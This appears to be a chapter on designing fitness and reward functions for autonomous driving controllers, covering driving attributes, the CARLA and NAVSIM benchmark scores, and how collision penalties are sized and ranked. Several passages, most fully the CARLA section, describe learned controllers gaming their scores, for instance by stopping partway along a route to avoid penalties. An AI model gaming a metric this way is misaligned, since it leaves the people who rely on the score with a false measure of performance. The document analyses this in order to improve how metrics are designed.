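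Specialisation is another problem. Togelius found that his co-evolved drivers mostly learned to race each other. He later used several populations at once, so that each driver met more varied opponents, and reported that this produced better drivers.

Those later experiments included a method without generations, in which a driver leaves the population after losing a set number of comparisons. If the two drivers being compared race each other, one can survive by blocking the other, even if it makes little progress itself. With several populations, two drivers from the same population are compared by how well each scores against a third driver from another population, so neither of the two can gain by blocking the other.

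Togelius also brought absolute fitness back into the single-population version by letting good drivers forget their defeats. At each comparison, the method multiplies a driver's count of losses by

F = 1 / e^(D(x − m))

where x is the driver's own score, m is the population's mean score and D sets the strength of the effect. With D at 0.5, a driver two points above the mean keeps 37% of its losses, while for one two points below, the count grows by a factor of 2.7. In early tests with noisy races, this made fitness rise faster at first, though it ended at about the same level.

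### Valuing a position before the game is over

A search that runs during play has to evaluate positions before the game ends. Gaina and colleagues used the game's current score to rate unfinished plans, which works well if points come often.

In the game from the 2007 competition, Togelius and colleagues let controllers simulate actions on a copy of the game. Suppose a controller plans ten steps ahead at 7 pixels per step, the speed limit that the organisers' weak driver kept to. A plan covers 70 pixels, and a car passes a waypoint by coming within 30 pixels of its centre, so any waypoint more than 100 pixels away is out of reach. New waypoints appear at random in a square of 400 by 400 pixels. Two random points in such a square are about 209 pixels apart on average, and only about one pair in six is within 100 pixels. Most of the time, then, every plan ends with the same score, so the score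 doesn't favour plans that drive towards the next waypoint.

Longer plans would help, but fewer of them could be simulated. Covering the average gap takes about 26 steps, so a limit of 900 simulated steps per decision allows only 34 plans instead of 90.

The alternative is to estimate what the position is worth beyond the points already earned. Distance to the current waypoint is the natural choice, but on its own it fails in an odd way. When the car passes a waypoint, the next one becomes current, and the distance jumps from about 30 pixels to 209 on average. Passing the waypoint looks like a loss, so the program would do better to hover just short of it. Counting waypoints as well solves this:

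V = w + (1 − d/566)

Here w is the number of waypoints passed during the plan, d is the distance to the current one, and 566 is the diagonal of the square in pixels. The value is about 0.95 just before the car passes a waypoint and at least 1 just afterwards, as long as the car is inside the square.

This function still ignores velocity. Two plans that end in the same place get the same value, even if one car is about to turn towards the next waypoint and the other is speeding away from it. Togelius and colleagues note that it is often better to brake before a waypoint, reaching it slightly later but the following one much sooner. An estimate of the time needed to reach the next two waypoints, based on the car's position and velocity, would account for this.

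An opponent complicates the estimate further, because a nearby waypoint has no value if the other car will reach it first. The evaluation function then has to include some prediction of the opponent's behaviour. The designer can also leave the estimate to a learning method. The competition software included controllers based on learned state values, which evolution or reinforcement learning could train. With these, the designer had to supply only the score for waypoints.

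## Measuring good driving

Unlike a race, an ordinary drive across town has no winner or lap time, and the people affected by it may disagree about how well it went. The passenger wants to arrive soon without being thrown about, the cyclist alongside wants room, and the taxi company wants low fuel bills. A fitness function for road driving has to combine such interests into one number or one ranking.

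### What a drive is judged on, and for whom

Knox and colleagues list the attributes that a driving score should cover and, separately, the people and organisations with a stake in it. The table below pairs the two lists in the most obvious way and adds a possible measure for each attribute.

| Attribute | Whom it mainly serves | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress and travel time | Passengers, taxi companies | Share of the route completed, minutes taken |
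| Collisions | Everyone on or near the road | Number of collisions, weighted by severity |
| Obeying the law | Regulators, other road users | Red lights run, time spent above the speed limit |
| Passenger experience | Passengers | Acceleration and jerk |
| Fuel consumption | The owner, wider society | Energy used per kilometre |
| Vehicle wear | The owner, the manufacturer | Brake and tyre wear per kilometre |
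| Effects on other road users | Drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | How often others have to brake or swerve |
| Effects beyond the road | Residents, the authority that maintains the roads | Emissions, damage to the road surface |

The right weights depend on the vehicle and the place. Knox and colleagues point out that driving culture differs between regions and that even the same car can serve different stakeholders at different times. They suggest that a designer would ideally write a separate function for each context or make the context an input to the controller.

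Nobody has a rigorous way to tell which of two functions better represents the stakeholders, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure this. In their experience, designers train controllers on a candidate function, watch them drive and consider whether the function might explain any behaviour that looks wrong.

### Turning the attributes into numbers

Progress is harder to measure than it seems. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, note that a car rewarded for speed or distance travelled can earn points while driving away from its destination. They recommend measuring the distance covered along the planned route. Many researchers instead set a target speed, usually based on the speed limit, and penalise deviations from it, but a fixed target does not adjust for rain or heavy traffic.

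For collisions, the simplest measure is a fixed deduction whenever one occurs. It makes a scrape in a car park as bad as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Some designers vary the deduction according to what the car hits, and others use the damage that the simulator computes, which is very hard to determine on a real road. A third option needs only the car's speed v at the moment of impact:

r = −x · (v² + 0.5)

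Here x sets the overall size of the penalty. With x = 1, the penalty is 4.5 points for a collision at 2 m/s and 196.5 points for one at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h).

None of this separates a driver that narrowly avoids a crash from one that stays well clear. Two measures of risk can do so, and both are times. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the vehicle ahead if neither changed speed:

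time to collision = gap / (own speed − speed of the vehicle ahead)

It exists only while the gap is closing. Time headway is how long the car would take to cover the gap at its own speed:

time headway = gap / own speed

| Situation | Gap | Own speed | Speed ahead | Time to collision | Time headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up with a slower car | 20 m | 15 m/s | 10 m/s | 4 s | 1.3 s |
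| Approaching a stationary queue | 45 m | 15 m/s | 0 m/s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Tailgating at a steady speed | 6 m | 15 m/s | 15 m/s | none | 0.4 s |

A typical penalty based on time to collision is zero above some threshold and rises as the time gets shorter. For example, if the threshold is 4 seconds and the penalty below it is the inverse of the time in seconds, the penalty is 0.5 points at 2 seconds and 2 points at half a second.

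Abouelazm and colleagues favour time to collision because a low value always requires an immediate response, whereas a short headway may not be critical. But the time-to-collision term deducts nothing from the tailgater's score until the car ahead brakes. If that car brakes at 6 m/s² and the tailgater takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, they collide after a second and a half. A designer who wants to discourage tailgating therefore needs a headway term as well.

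Lane offset is the sideways distance between the middle of the car and the middle of its lane. A car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.85 metres to spare on each side when centred, so it is still inside the lane at an offset of half a metre but over the line at one metre. A penalty proportional to the offset treats crossing the line at one metre as only twice as bad as staying in the lane at half a metre. It also penalises a driver who moves over to give a cyclist more room.

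The usual measure of comfort is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If a driver goes from steady speed to braking at 3 m/s² over one second, the jerk is 3 m/s³. If the driver reaches the same deceleration in a fifth of a second, the jerk is 15 m/s³, and the passengers' heads go forward. Designers also penalise strong acceleration and large steering angles. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, the prevailing industry standard for comfort rates the vibrations that reach a passenger's spine, and its results depend on the passenger's age and height. This makes it impractical for a taxi, whose passengers keep changing. Abouelazm and colleagues also warn that penalising hard braking, as two of the publications they reviewed do, may conflict with safety.

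Compliance with traffic law can be the hardest attribute to score, because some rules take priority over others. For instance, a driver may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The reward functions in the 2024 review mostly cover basic rules such as staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit, and none of them can relax one rule in favour of another.

### What researchers reward and what they leave out

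CARLA is an open-source simulator with city streets, traffic and pedestrians, which researchers use to train and test driving controllers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA and lists those that include each reward term. The counts below are the number of papers listed for each term.

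| Reward term | Papers listed |
|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions | 72 |
| Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Penalty for lane offset | 38 |
| Pointing along the lane or towards the next waypoint | 31 |
| Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Penalty for large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Penalty for breaking traffic rules | 7 |
| Penalty for jerk | 4 |

More papers reward staying near the middle of the lane than reward reaching the destination. Lane rewards give the learner information at every step, while the reward for arrival comes once, if at all. Knox and colleagues count lane offset, a behavioural term, among the rules of thumb that can discourage good driving. The low figure for traffic rules probably understates how many researchers care about them, since some score speeding or leaving the lane under other headings.

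Delavari and colleagues' table of reward terms has no entry for fuel, wear or emissions. A year earlier, Abouelazm and colleagues found that the functions they reviewed consistently ignored fuel efficiency and cost. Nine of the publications left out comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving context. Most added the terms together without weights, so safety had no formal priority over progress.

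Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, published a complete reward with its weights, which makes the trade-offs visible. Their simulated car drives on a three-lane freeway and chooses an action once a second. At each step the reward subtracts five things:

- a term for closeness to any vehicle in the same lane, which is 1 at the minimum safe distance and falls to 0.05 three metres beyond it, with weight 1
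- the square of the difference between actual and desired speed, with weight 0.5
- a fixed amount for coming within the minimum safe distance, which the function treats as a collision, with weight 20
- the square of the change in speed since the last step, with weight 0.01
- a fixed amount for a change of lane, with weight 0.01

A "collision" therefore carries a penalty of at least 21 points in the step in which it occurs. Driving 2 m/s below the desired speed is penalised by 2 points a second, and driving 6.5 m/s below it by just over 21, so one second stuck behind a slow lorry can be penalised as heavily as a collision. The car can normally overtake, for a penalty of a hundredth of a point, and Makantasis and colleagues added separate safety rules on top of the learned policy. But they set the weights by trial and error, and the sum itself does not limit how much risk a delay can justify.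 They also report that if the weight on speed is too small, the car may drive very slowly or stand still.

The function does not measure the effect on other traffic. Makantasis and colleagues therefore call the resulting policy "selfish" and say it could impair traffic flow on the whole road.

### The CARLA driving score

Because every team writes its own reward, the rewards cannot serve to compare controllers. The measures used for testing vary widely too. Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different ones. The CARLA leaderboard, a public competition in which controllers drive set routes through simulated traffic, offers a common score. For each route,

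driving score = R · P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The final result is the mean over all routes.

The formula for P changed in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, every infraction multiplied the score by a fixed factor, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so two such collisions left 0.36 of it. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaced this with

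P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …)

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is the coefficient for that type.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | P in 2.1 after one infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
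| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The first infraction lowers the score by about the same amount under both formulas, but repeated infractions lower it less under the new one. Ten collisions with vehicles reduce the score to 0.6% of its unpenalised value under the old formula and 12.5% under the new one.

CARLA also penalises driving much more slowly than nearby traffic, and failing to get past certain blocked situations within four minutes. Distance driven off the road doesn't count towards the score. The trial ends if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 seconds.

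The score covers progress, collisions and traffic law, but has no term for comfort, following distance, fuel use or vehicle wear. The CARLA RAI Challenge, a separate competition on the same simulator, does assess environmental impact (*RAI Leaderboard*).

Some trade-offs among the things the score covers are hard to defend. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, which is higher than the 45 for a car that covers 45% of the route without any infraction and then gets stuck.

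### Why stopping early paid

The old formula had a more practical flaw. Suppose a controller hits other vehicles at random, five times per full route on average. Over a share x of the route it has 5x collisions on average, but the actual number N varies from trial to trial. If the collisions are independent, N follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for random events at a steady rate, and the average value of the penalty factor is

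E[0.6ᴺ] = exp(−5x · (1 − 0.6)) = exp(−2x)

The expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore x · exp(−2x). As the car drives on, x grows steadily while exp(−2x) shrinks. Their product peaks at x = 0.5 and then falls. The last column of the table below shows the same driver's expected score under the 2025 formula.

| Share of the route driven | Expected collisions | Expected score, version 2.0 | Expected score, version 2.1 |
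|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.184 | 0.218 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 0.167 | 0.244 |
| 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.135 | 0.257 |

Under version 2.0, this driver would do best to park halfway.

In general, if a driver has k collisions per full route on average and each multiplies the score by p, the best stopping point is

x = 1 / (k · (1 − p))

provided that this is less than 1. With p = 0.6, anyone with fewer than 2.5 expected collisions should finish the route. The incentive to stop therefore affects only weak drivers. That would be little comfort to someone using the score as a fitness function, because almost every controller in an early generation is a weak driver. The search could learn to park long before it learned to avoid collisions.

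Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked this out for the real competition and then tried it. They summarised a controller's infractions in a coefficient I, the factor by which its score shrinks per kilometre. On a route of L kilometres the score is then roughly

100 · x · I^(xL)

This treats infractions as a steady loss of score instead of random events, which moves the peak a little. For routes averaging 10.3 kilometres, stopping early raises the score whenever I is below 0.907, meaning that infractions remove more than about 9% of the score per kilometre. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own controller, so its best stopping point was after 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of the route.

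Their controller was a neural network trained to imitate a rule-based driver. They programmed it to set its target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres and compared the results on 20 long routes, averaging three evaluations of each version.

| | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.53% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops early | 11.47% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

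The score rose more than fivefold although the driving was no better. The rule-based driver that the network imitated, which could use the simulator's internal data, completed 92% of the distance and scored 40.20 without stopping early.

The best entries on the competition's secret test routes completed no more than 18.1% of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion alone doesn't show that a stop was deliberate, since a controller may also get stuck. But when the CARLA organisers announced version 2.1, they explained that participants had learned to look for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route.

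Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed multiplying route completion by the coefficient I. Since I is a rate per kilometre, driving further at the same standard doesn't lower it, and the score rises in proportion to distance. The organisers instead chose the formula with the sum in the denominator, which they describe as linear, though it is a reciprocal. This formula removes the incentive to stop early, at least when infractions occur at random at a steady rate. The expected score then always rises with distance, whatever the mix of infractions, because no coefficient exceeds 1. The increase can be small, however. In the example, the second half of the route adds only 0.039.

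The CARLA team warns that scores from the two versions are not comparable. The change generally raised scores, so a higher score after March 2025 may reflect only the new formula. Recent work such as *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) treats avoiding collisions as the main way to score well under the current version, 2.1, partly because a collision can also stop the car from making further progress.

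### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM, another widely used benchmark, works from recordings of real traffic. The controller receives the sensor data for one moment and plans a path, and a simple simulation checks what would happen if the car followed it. The other road users don't react to the car. The first version's score, called PDMS, was

PDMS = NC · DAC · (5 · TTC + 5 · EP + 2 · C) / 12

The two factors in front of the bracket are strict conditions. NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and 0.5 or 0 otherwise, and DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. The bracket is a weighted average of three softer measures. TTC is 1 if the time to collision stays acceptable and 0 otherwise, EP measures progress from 0 to 1, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable and 0 otherwise.

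| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good progress, no problems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.92 |
| The same, but with harsh braking | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, but too close to a collision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| No progress at all | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Good progress, but off the road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

Comfort can never make up for leaving the road, although it could in a plain sum. Among plans that meet the strict conditions, a high score on one term can still offset a low score on another. A car that makes no progress scores 0.58, higher than a car that makes good progress but comes too close to another vehicle. This cautious ordering is reasonable for a short plan, but it would be a poor one if a controller could collect 0.58 indefinitely by staying where it was.

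The first version of the score had no term for traffic lights. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025), which describes a controller trained on both human demonstrations and rule-based scores, added terms for obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and an extended measure of comfort, to catch unsafe behaviour that the original measures missed. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) built on both the original score and this adaptation to produce the extended score, EPDMS. NAVSIM adopted EPDMS in version 2.0, released on 28 February 2025, and several updates followed that spring.

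NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* lists the changes. Driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights became additional multiplying factors. Lane keeping and extended comfort joined the weighted average. The new version also filters out penalties that the car did not deserve. The general form, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives it, covers both versions:

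score = (product of the penalty factors) × (weighted average of the other measures)

Each penalty factor can also carry an exponent, which makes it stricter or more lenient.

The lane-keeping measure avoids some of the problems with plain lane offset. It penalises a car only for staying too far from the centre line for an extended time, so a brief move to give a cyclist room need not incur a penalty. NAVSIM also disables the measure at intersections.

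Scores labelled EPDMS can be calculated in different ways. NAVSIM's second version evaluates driving in two stages and combines the results for each scene. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes an adaptation for Autoware's driving software that keeps the formula for a single planned path but omits the combination step. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which version and procedure each one used.

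## Choosing the kind and size of a penalty

A penalty is a loss of score or rank, or an early end to a trial, for a violation such as a collision. Its effect depends on what else the fitness function rewards. Suppose a fitness function gives 1 point per kilometre of progress, and four cars each drive one trial.

| Car | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 km | 0 |
| B | 10 km | 1 |
| C | 10 km | 3 |
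| D | 0 km (stays parked) | 0 |

Most designers would rank A first, but the parked car is harder to rank. It is useless but harmless, which arguably makes it a better finished product than a car that crashes. But it is probably a worse parent for the next generation than B, which can already drive and only has to learn to avoid one collision.

### A fixed deduction

The simplest penalty deducts k points for every collision:

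score = distance − k · collisions

The choice of k determines the order of the cars.

| Deduction k | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| between 0 and 0.67 | B, C, A, D |
| between 0.67 and 2 | B, A, C, D |
| between 2 and 3.33 | A, B, C, D |
| between 3.33 and 10 | A, B, D, C |
| above 10 | A, D, B, C |

The order changes wherever two cars tie. B and A tie when 10 − k = 8, so at k = 2, and B ties with the parked car at k = 10. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call such a value the critical penalty coefficient. For two candidates, one of which gets further but commits more violations, it is

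critical k = difference in progress / difference in violations

If k is below all the critical values, the cars stay in order of distance, and the deduction only breaks the tie between B and C. If k is above all the critical values, the cars are ranked from fewest collisions to most, and distance only separates cars with the same number. Runarsson and Yao call the first case underpenalisation and the second overpenalisation. The critical values depend on the current population, so a deduction that works in one generation may be too small or too large in another.

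When k is below 2, a driver that saves two kilometres by scraping a wall gains more than it loses to the deduction. At k = 1, it comes out a point ahead, so the search will favour drivers that scrape the wall.

Published deductions can be surprisingly low by this measure. In *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a driver by reinforcement learning, deducting 5 points per collision. The driver earned 1.5 points for each unit of distance along the lane, up to half a point per step for speed, and 10 points for arriving. If the unit is a metre, a collision cancels the distance reward for just over three metres of road. Yang and colleagues also relied on a separate optimiser, which chose the car's actions subject to constraints on road boundaries and obstacles.

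A crash can also lower the score less than a long delay does, as with the freeway driver's reward described earlier. In an example that Abouelazm and colleagues repeat from Knox and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the road and the car scores higher by driving into it than by waiting.

With k above 10, the parked car outranks B. This does no harm once the population contains a driver like A, but early generations may contain only parked cars and cars that crash. The search then breeds from the parked cars, whose offspring mostly stay parked. Runarsson and Yao explain more generally that candidates that violate a constraint can be intermediate steps between acceptable ones, and that a very large penalty removes these steps.

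Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022) trained drivers in the CARLA simulator for *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*. Their reward deducts 1 point at each step in which the car is more than two metres off its line. They warn that if this penalty is excessive, the car tends to wait until the trial runs out. Their warning is about the penalty for leaving the lane, although the 200 points they deduct for a collision seem far more likely to stop a car from moving.

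But 200 points is not much on their scale. At each step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the car earns points equal to its speed in m/s, so it earns about 8 points per step at the desired 8 m/s. It also loses 0.1 points per step to encourage it to keep moving, so a car that stays parked for a full trial of 1,000 steps ends with −100. A car that drives at 8 m/s for 1.3 seconds and then crashes scores slightly higher, if we ignore the smaller terms and the discounting of later rewards. The pressure to avoid crashes comes partly from the fact that a collision ends the trial and cuts off all further reward.

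The learning algorithm also matters. Gao and colleagues tested several driving controllers for 500 steps on random roads and counted a drive as incomplete if it had no accident but earned 300 points or fewer. With their own method, 0.3% of drives were incomplete, compared with 41% for SAC, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. SAC had learned to drive only in a straight line, so its result does not necessarily show that the penalties made its driving overcautious.

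### How large a deduction has to be

A deduction enforces a limit when no car that violates it can outscore the best car that respects it. If the best collision-free car covers f₀ kilometres, this requires

k > (distance − f₀) / collisions

for every car that collides. In the example the threshold is 2, because B gains two kilometres with its one collision, whereas C needs three collisions for the same gain. Any k between 2 and 10 puts A first and still ranks B above the parked car, so a deduction of 3 serves the search better than one of 1,000.

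The threshold depends on A, which is unknown before the search. If the best collision-free driver could cover only 3 km, the threshold would be 7. A deduction larger than the greatest possible distance is always sufficient, but it also puts every car that collides below the parked one. The designer therefore cannot both guarantee in advance that the deduction is large enough and score clumsy driving above not driving at all.

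The less often a driver collides, the larger the deduction k must be to outweigh the extra distance it gains. Suppose another driver covers 8.5 km on average and collides in one trial out of 100. Its mean score is 8.5 − 0.01k, which is lower than A's 8 only if k exceeds 50. If it collided in one trial out of 10,000, k would have to exceed 5,000. For any fixed k, a small enough risk of collision would still be worth taking for the extra 0.5 km.

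The shape of the penalty matters too when a violation can be arbitrarily small. A common form uses the square of the violation, as in the formula that Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, gives for the usual penalty method. For a score to be maximised, it is

score = f − R · v²

where f is the score without penalties, v is the size of the violation and R sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose each km/h above the speed limit gains a driver 1 point. The score v − R · v² is highest at v = 1/(2R), so the best driver exceeds the limit by 0.5 km/h if R is 1 and by 0.05 km/h if R is 10. The excess shrinks but never reaches zero. With a penalty of R · v, any R above 1 makes it best to obey the limit. Squaring is still useful where small violations hardly matter and large ones are dangerous.

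Deb tested different values of the penalty parameter R on the problem of choosing four dimensions of a welded beam under five constraints. He ran a genetic algorithm 50 times for each value, with about 40,000 candidate designs per run. With R = 1, 13 runs never found a design that met all the constraints, and only three came within 10% of the best known result. With much larger values, every run found a design that met the constraints, but in most runs the best design was more than 50% worse than the best known.

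He attributes the second failure to the advantage that a large penalty gives the first acceptable design. That design beats everything else in the population, its copies take over, and the search stops improving. A controller that keeps the car parked could take over a population of bad drivers in the same way.

### Penalties that grow with severity

A fixed deduction gives a car no reason to brake once a collision has become unavoidable. Cai and Hsu (2021), in *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving*, avoid this in a program that plans ahead while it drives through dense simulated traffic. It uses the speed-based penalty described earlier, with a very large multiplier:

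penalty = 1000 · (v² + 0.5)

Here v is the speed of the collision in metres per second. A collision at 6 m/s, the car's top speed, loses 36,500 points, and one at 3 m/s loses 9,500, so braking from 6 to 3 m/s just before the impact reduces the penalty by 27,000 points. The constant 0.5 ensures that even the gentlest contact loses 500 points.

The other terms are small. Standing still loses 4 points per step, a lane change 4 and each deceleration 0.1. A car would have to wait 125 steps to lose as many points as in the gentlest collision, and 9,125 steps to match one at full speed. Waiting therefore scores better than colliding unless the delay is very long, in which case a planner that looked far enough ahead could still choose a gentle collision.

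Large penalties also make learning harder. Cai and Hsu's planner uses a neural network to estimate how many points the car will earn after the last simulated step. This value changes sharply near a possible collision, which makes it hard for the network to learn. Because the reward is a sum, Cai and Hsu could train the network to estimate two quantities separately, one for speed and smoothness and one for collisions, and add the results.

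Severity can be measured for other violations too. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) compares three measures of how severely a driver violates a 45 km/h speed limit, which give different results for the drivers below.

| Driver | Broke the limit (1 = yes) | Seconds above it | Seconds × greatest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
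| 46 km/h for 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 46 km/h for 60 seconds | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 75 km/h for 10 seconds | 1 | 10 | 300 |

Under the yes-or-no measure, a driver who has exceeded the limit once receives no further penalty for speeding during the rest of the trial. The second measure gives the driver a reason to slow down again, and the third also distinguishes slight speeding from dangerous speeding. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person hit. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, as does Cai and Hsu's penalty.

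A graded near-miss penalty, like the earlier one based on time to collision, extends the scale to drivers that have not collided at all. It can also use distance. With d as the distance to the nearest obstacle and d₀ as the distance that the designer considers safe, a car could lose

w · (1 − d/d₀)

points at every step in which d is less than d₀. The loss rises from zero at the safe distance to w at contact. Among drivers that keep crashing, it also favours those that come closer to avoiding the crash.

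Because a near-miss penalty applies at every step, it can add up to more than the penalty for the collision it is meant to prevent. Gao and colleagues deduct 10 points for each step in which the car is within eight metres of the vehicle ahead, measured between centres, and is not braking hard. After two seconds, these deductions total 200 points, the same as the penalty for a collision. A designer should calculate the largest total that a near-miss penalty can reach in one trial and compare it with the collision penalty.

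Penalties can also depend on the kind of contact. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony trained by reinforcement learning to drive in its racing game and presented in 2022, had separate penalties for any contact with another car, for running into the back of one, and for unsporting collisions. They are separate because a penalty for all contact also applies to a driver hit by another car. If that penalty is too large, the driver may learn to give way whenever another car comes near, but without it the driver may learn to push against its opponents. An additional penalty for contact that is clearly the driver's fault lets the designer discourage ramming without making the driver give way too readily.

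### Multiplying the score or rejecting the controller

With a multiplying factor p for each collision, as in the old CARLA formula, a car in the example scores

score = distance · pⁿ

where n is the number of collisions. With p = 0.6, the four cars score 8, 6, 2.16 and 0. The parked car is last whatever the value of p, as long as p is above zero, because it has no progress to multiply.

The factor also deducts fewer points from a bad driver than from a good one. A car that has covered one kilometre loses 0.4 points for a collision, while a car that has covered ten kilometres loses 4. Early in the search, when every car crashes, this means a car can still raise its score by driving further. Later, it can mean a car scores better by stopping early, as happened in the CARLA competition.

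Like a small deduction, a factor doesn't enforce a limit. With p = 0.6, B beats any collision-free car that covers less than 6 km, and with p above 0.8 it beats A. The designer also has to make sure that the score is never negative before the multiplication, because a collision would then improve it. With p = 0.6, a score of −10 would rise to −6.

Rejection is stricter because the search discards every controller that commits a violation and generates others in its place. In the example, only A and the parked car remain. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size, but the search can no longer use the fact that B drives better than C. If the first generation contains no driver like A, only parked cars survive, all scoring zero, and the bootstrap problem arises.

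According to Runarsson and Yao, the traditional form of evolution strategies, a family of evolutionary algorithms, accepts only violation-free candidates from the start. To find them, it may first run a separate search that minimises violations. That search would be of little use for driving, because the easiest way for a controller to avoid violations is not to move.

Rejection also depends heavily on luck. If drivers are rejected for any collision in 20 trials, one that collides in 2% of trials has a 67% chance of passing, while one that collides in 1% has an 18% chance of being rejected. The search will therefore sometimes keep the worse driver and discard the better one. A deduction averaged over the same trials would reduce the effect of a single collision.

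### Ranking instead of adding

Deb proposed a way to compare candidates without choosing a penalty size. His method uses tournaments of two and three rules:

1. A candidate without violations beats one with violations.
2. Between two candidates without violations, the one with the better score wins.
3. Between two candidates with violations, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

No comparison weighs progress against collisions, so the designer needs no exchange rate between them. The rules can also be written as a fitness function, in which a car that collides scores less than the worst collision-free car in the population:

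score = lowest collision-free score − collisions

In the example, the lowest collision-free score is the parked car's 0, so B scores −1 and C scores −3, while A and D keep their scores of 8 and 0. The order is A, D, B, C, the same as with a deduction above 10. Unlike rejection, the rules keep B ahead of C, so a population in which every car crashes can still improve. But they also rank the parked car above every driver that collides.

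These rules still require some weighting. If a driver can both collide and speed, the third rule needs a total violation, so the designer has to decide how many seconds of speeding equal a collision. Deb divides each violation by the size of its limit to put them all on a similar scale, but a collision has no natural limit to divide by.

Deb reports much better results with the rules than with ordinary penalties on the welded beam problem. In one version, 28 of 50 runs came within 1% of the best known result, and in longer runs with an added mutation step, all 50 came within 0.1%. But he had also switched from representing designs as strings of bits to representing them as real numbers. When he combined the rules with strings of bits, no run came within 50% of the best known result, whereas three runs with the small ordinary penalty had come within 10%. Much of the improvement on this problem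 therefore came from the change in representation, and the results don't show that the rules are better than a well-chosen penalty.

Runarsson and Yao provide a cleaner test of whether violation-free candidates should always come first. Their method, stochastic ranking, begins with the population in random order and passes through the list repeatedly, comparing neighbours:

1. If neither neighbour has a violation, the one with the better score goes ahead.
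2. Otherwise, with probability P, the method ignores violations and again puts the better score ahead.
3. With probability 1 − P, it puts the smaller violation ahead.

The passes continue until one changes nothing or the number of passes reaches the population size. With P = 0.45, B has a 45% chance of being ranked ahead of the parked car each time the two are compared, and the same chance against A. Because P is below one half, the method more often ranks the car with fewer collisions ahead, but some drivers like B will still become parents.

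Runarsson and Yao tried several values of P on 13 mathematical test problems, with 30 runs for each. With P = 0, violation-free candidates always come first, much as under Deb's rules. Tolerating some violations, with P = 0.45, gave better results on six problems and about equally good results on the other seven. With P = 0.475 most results improved further, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs found any candidate that met the constraints. None of the problems involved driving or chance, so a designer would have to find a suitable P by experiment.

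These methods change only which candidates the search selects. The chapter *Constrained evolutionary optimization* concludes more generally that different penalty functions are equivalent to different selection schemes. In the four-car example, deductions of 11 and 11,000 have the same effect on a search that uses tournaments or ranks, because both put the cars in the same order. Their effects differ once the search averages scores over several trials.

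### Rules in order of priority

When traffic rules conflict, classifying behaviour only as with or without violations doesn't determine which rule should give way. Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a company that builds self-driving cars, developed rulebooks to settle such conflicts. A rulebook is a set of violation measures, like those for speeding and collisions above, with an order of priority. When two behaviours are compared, a lower-priority rule matters only if the higher ones don't decide between them.

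Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line. If the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line, the car crosses. But if crossing would lead to a collision with oncoming traffic, both options break the highest rule. For this case, Censi and colleagues split the collision rule in two and rank collisions that are the car's own fault above collisions that others cause. The car then hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of the oncoming vehicle. They have no category of forbidden outcomes, because a car on the road has to do something even when all its options are bad.

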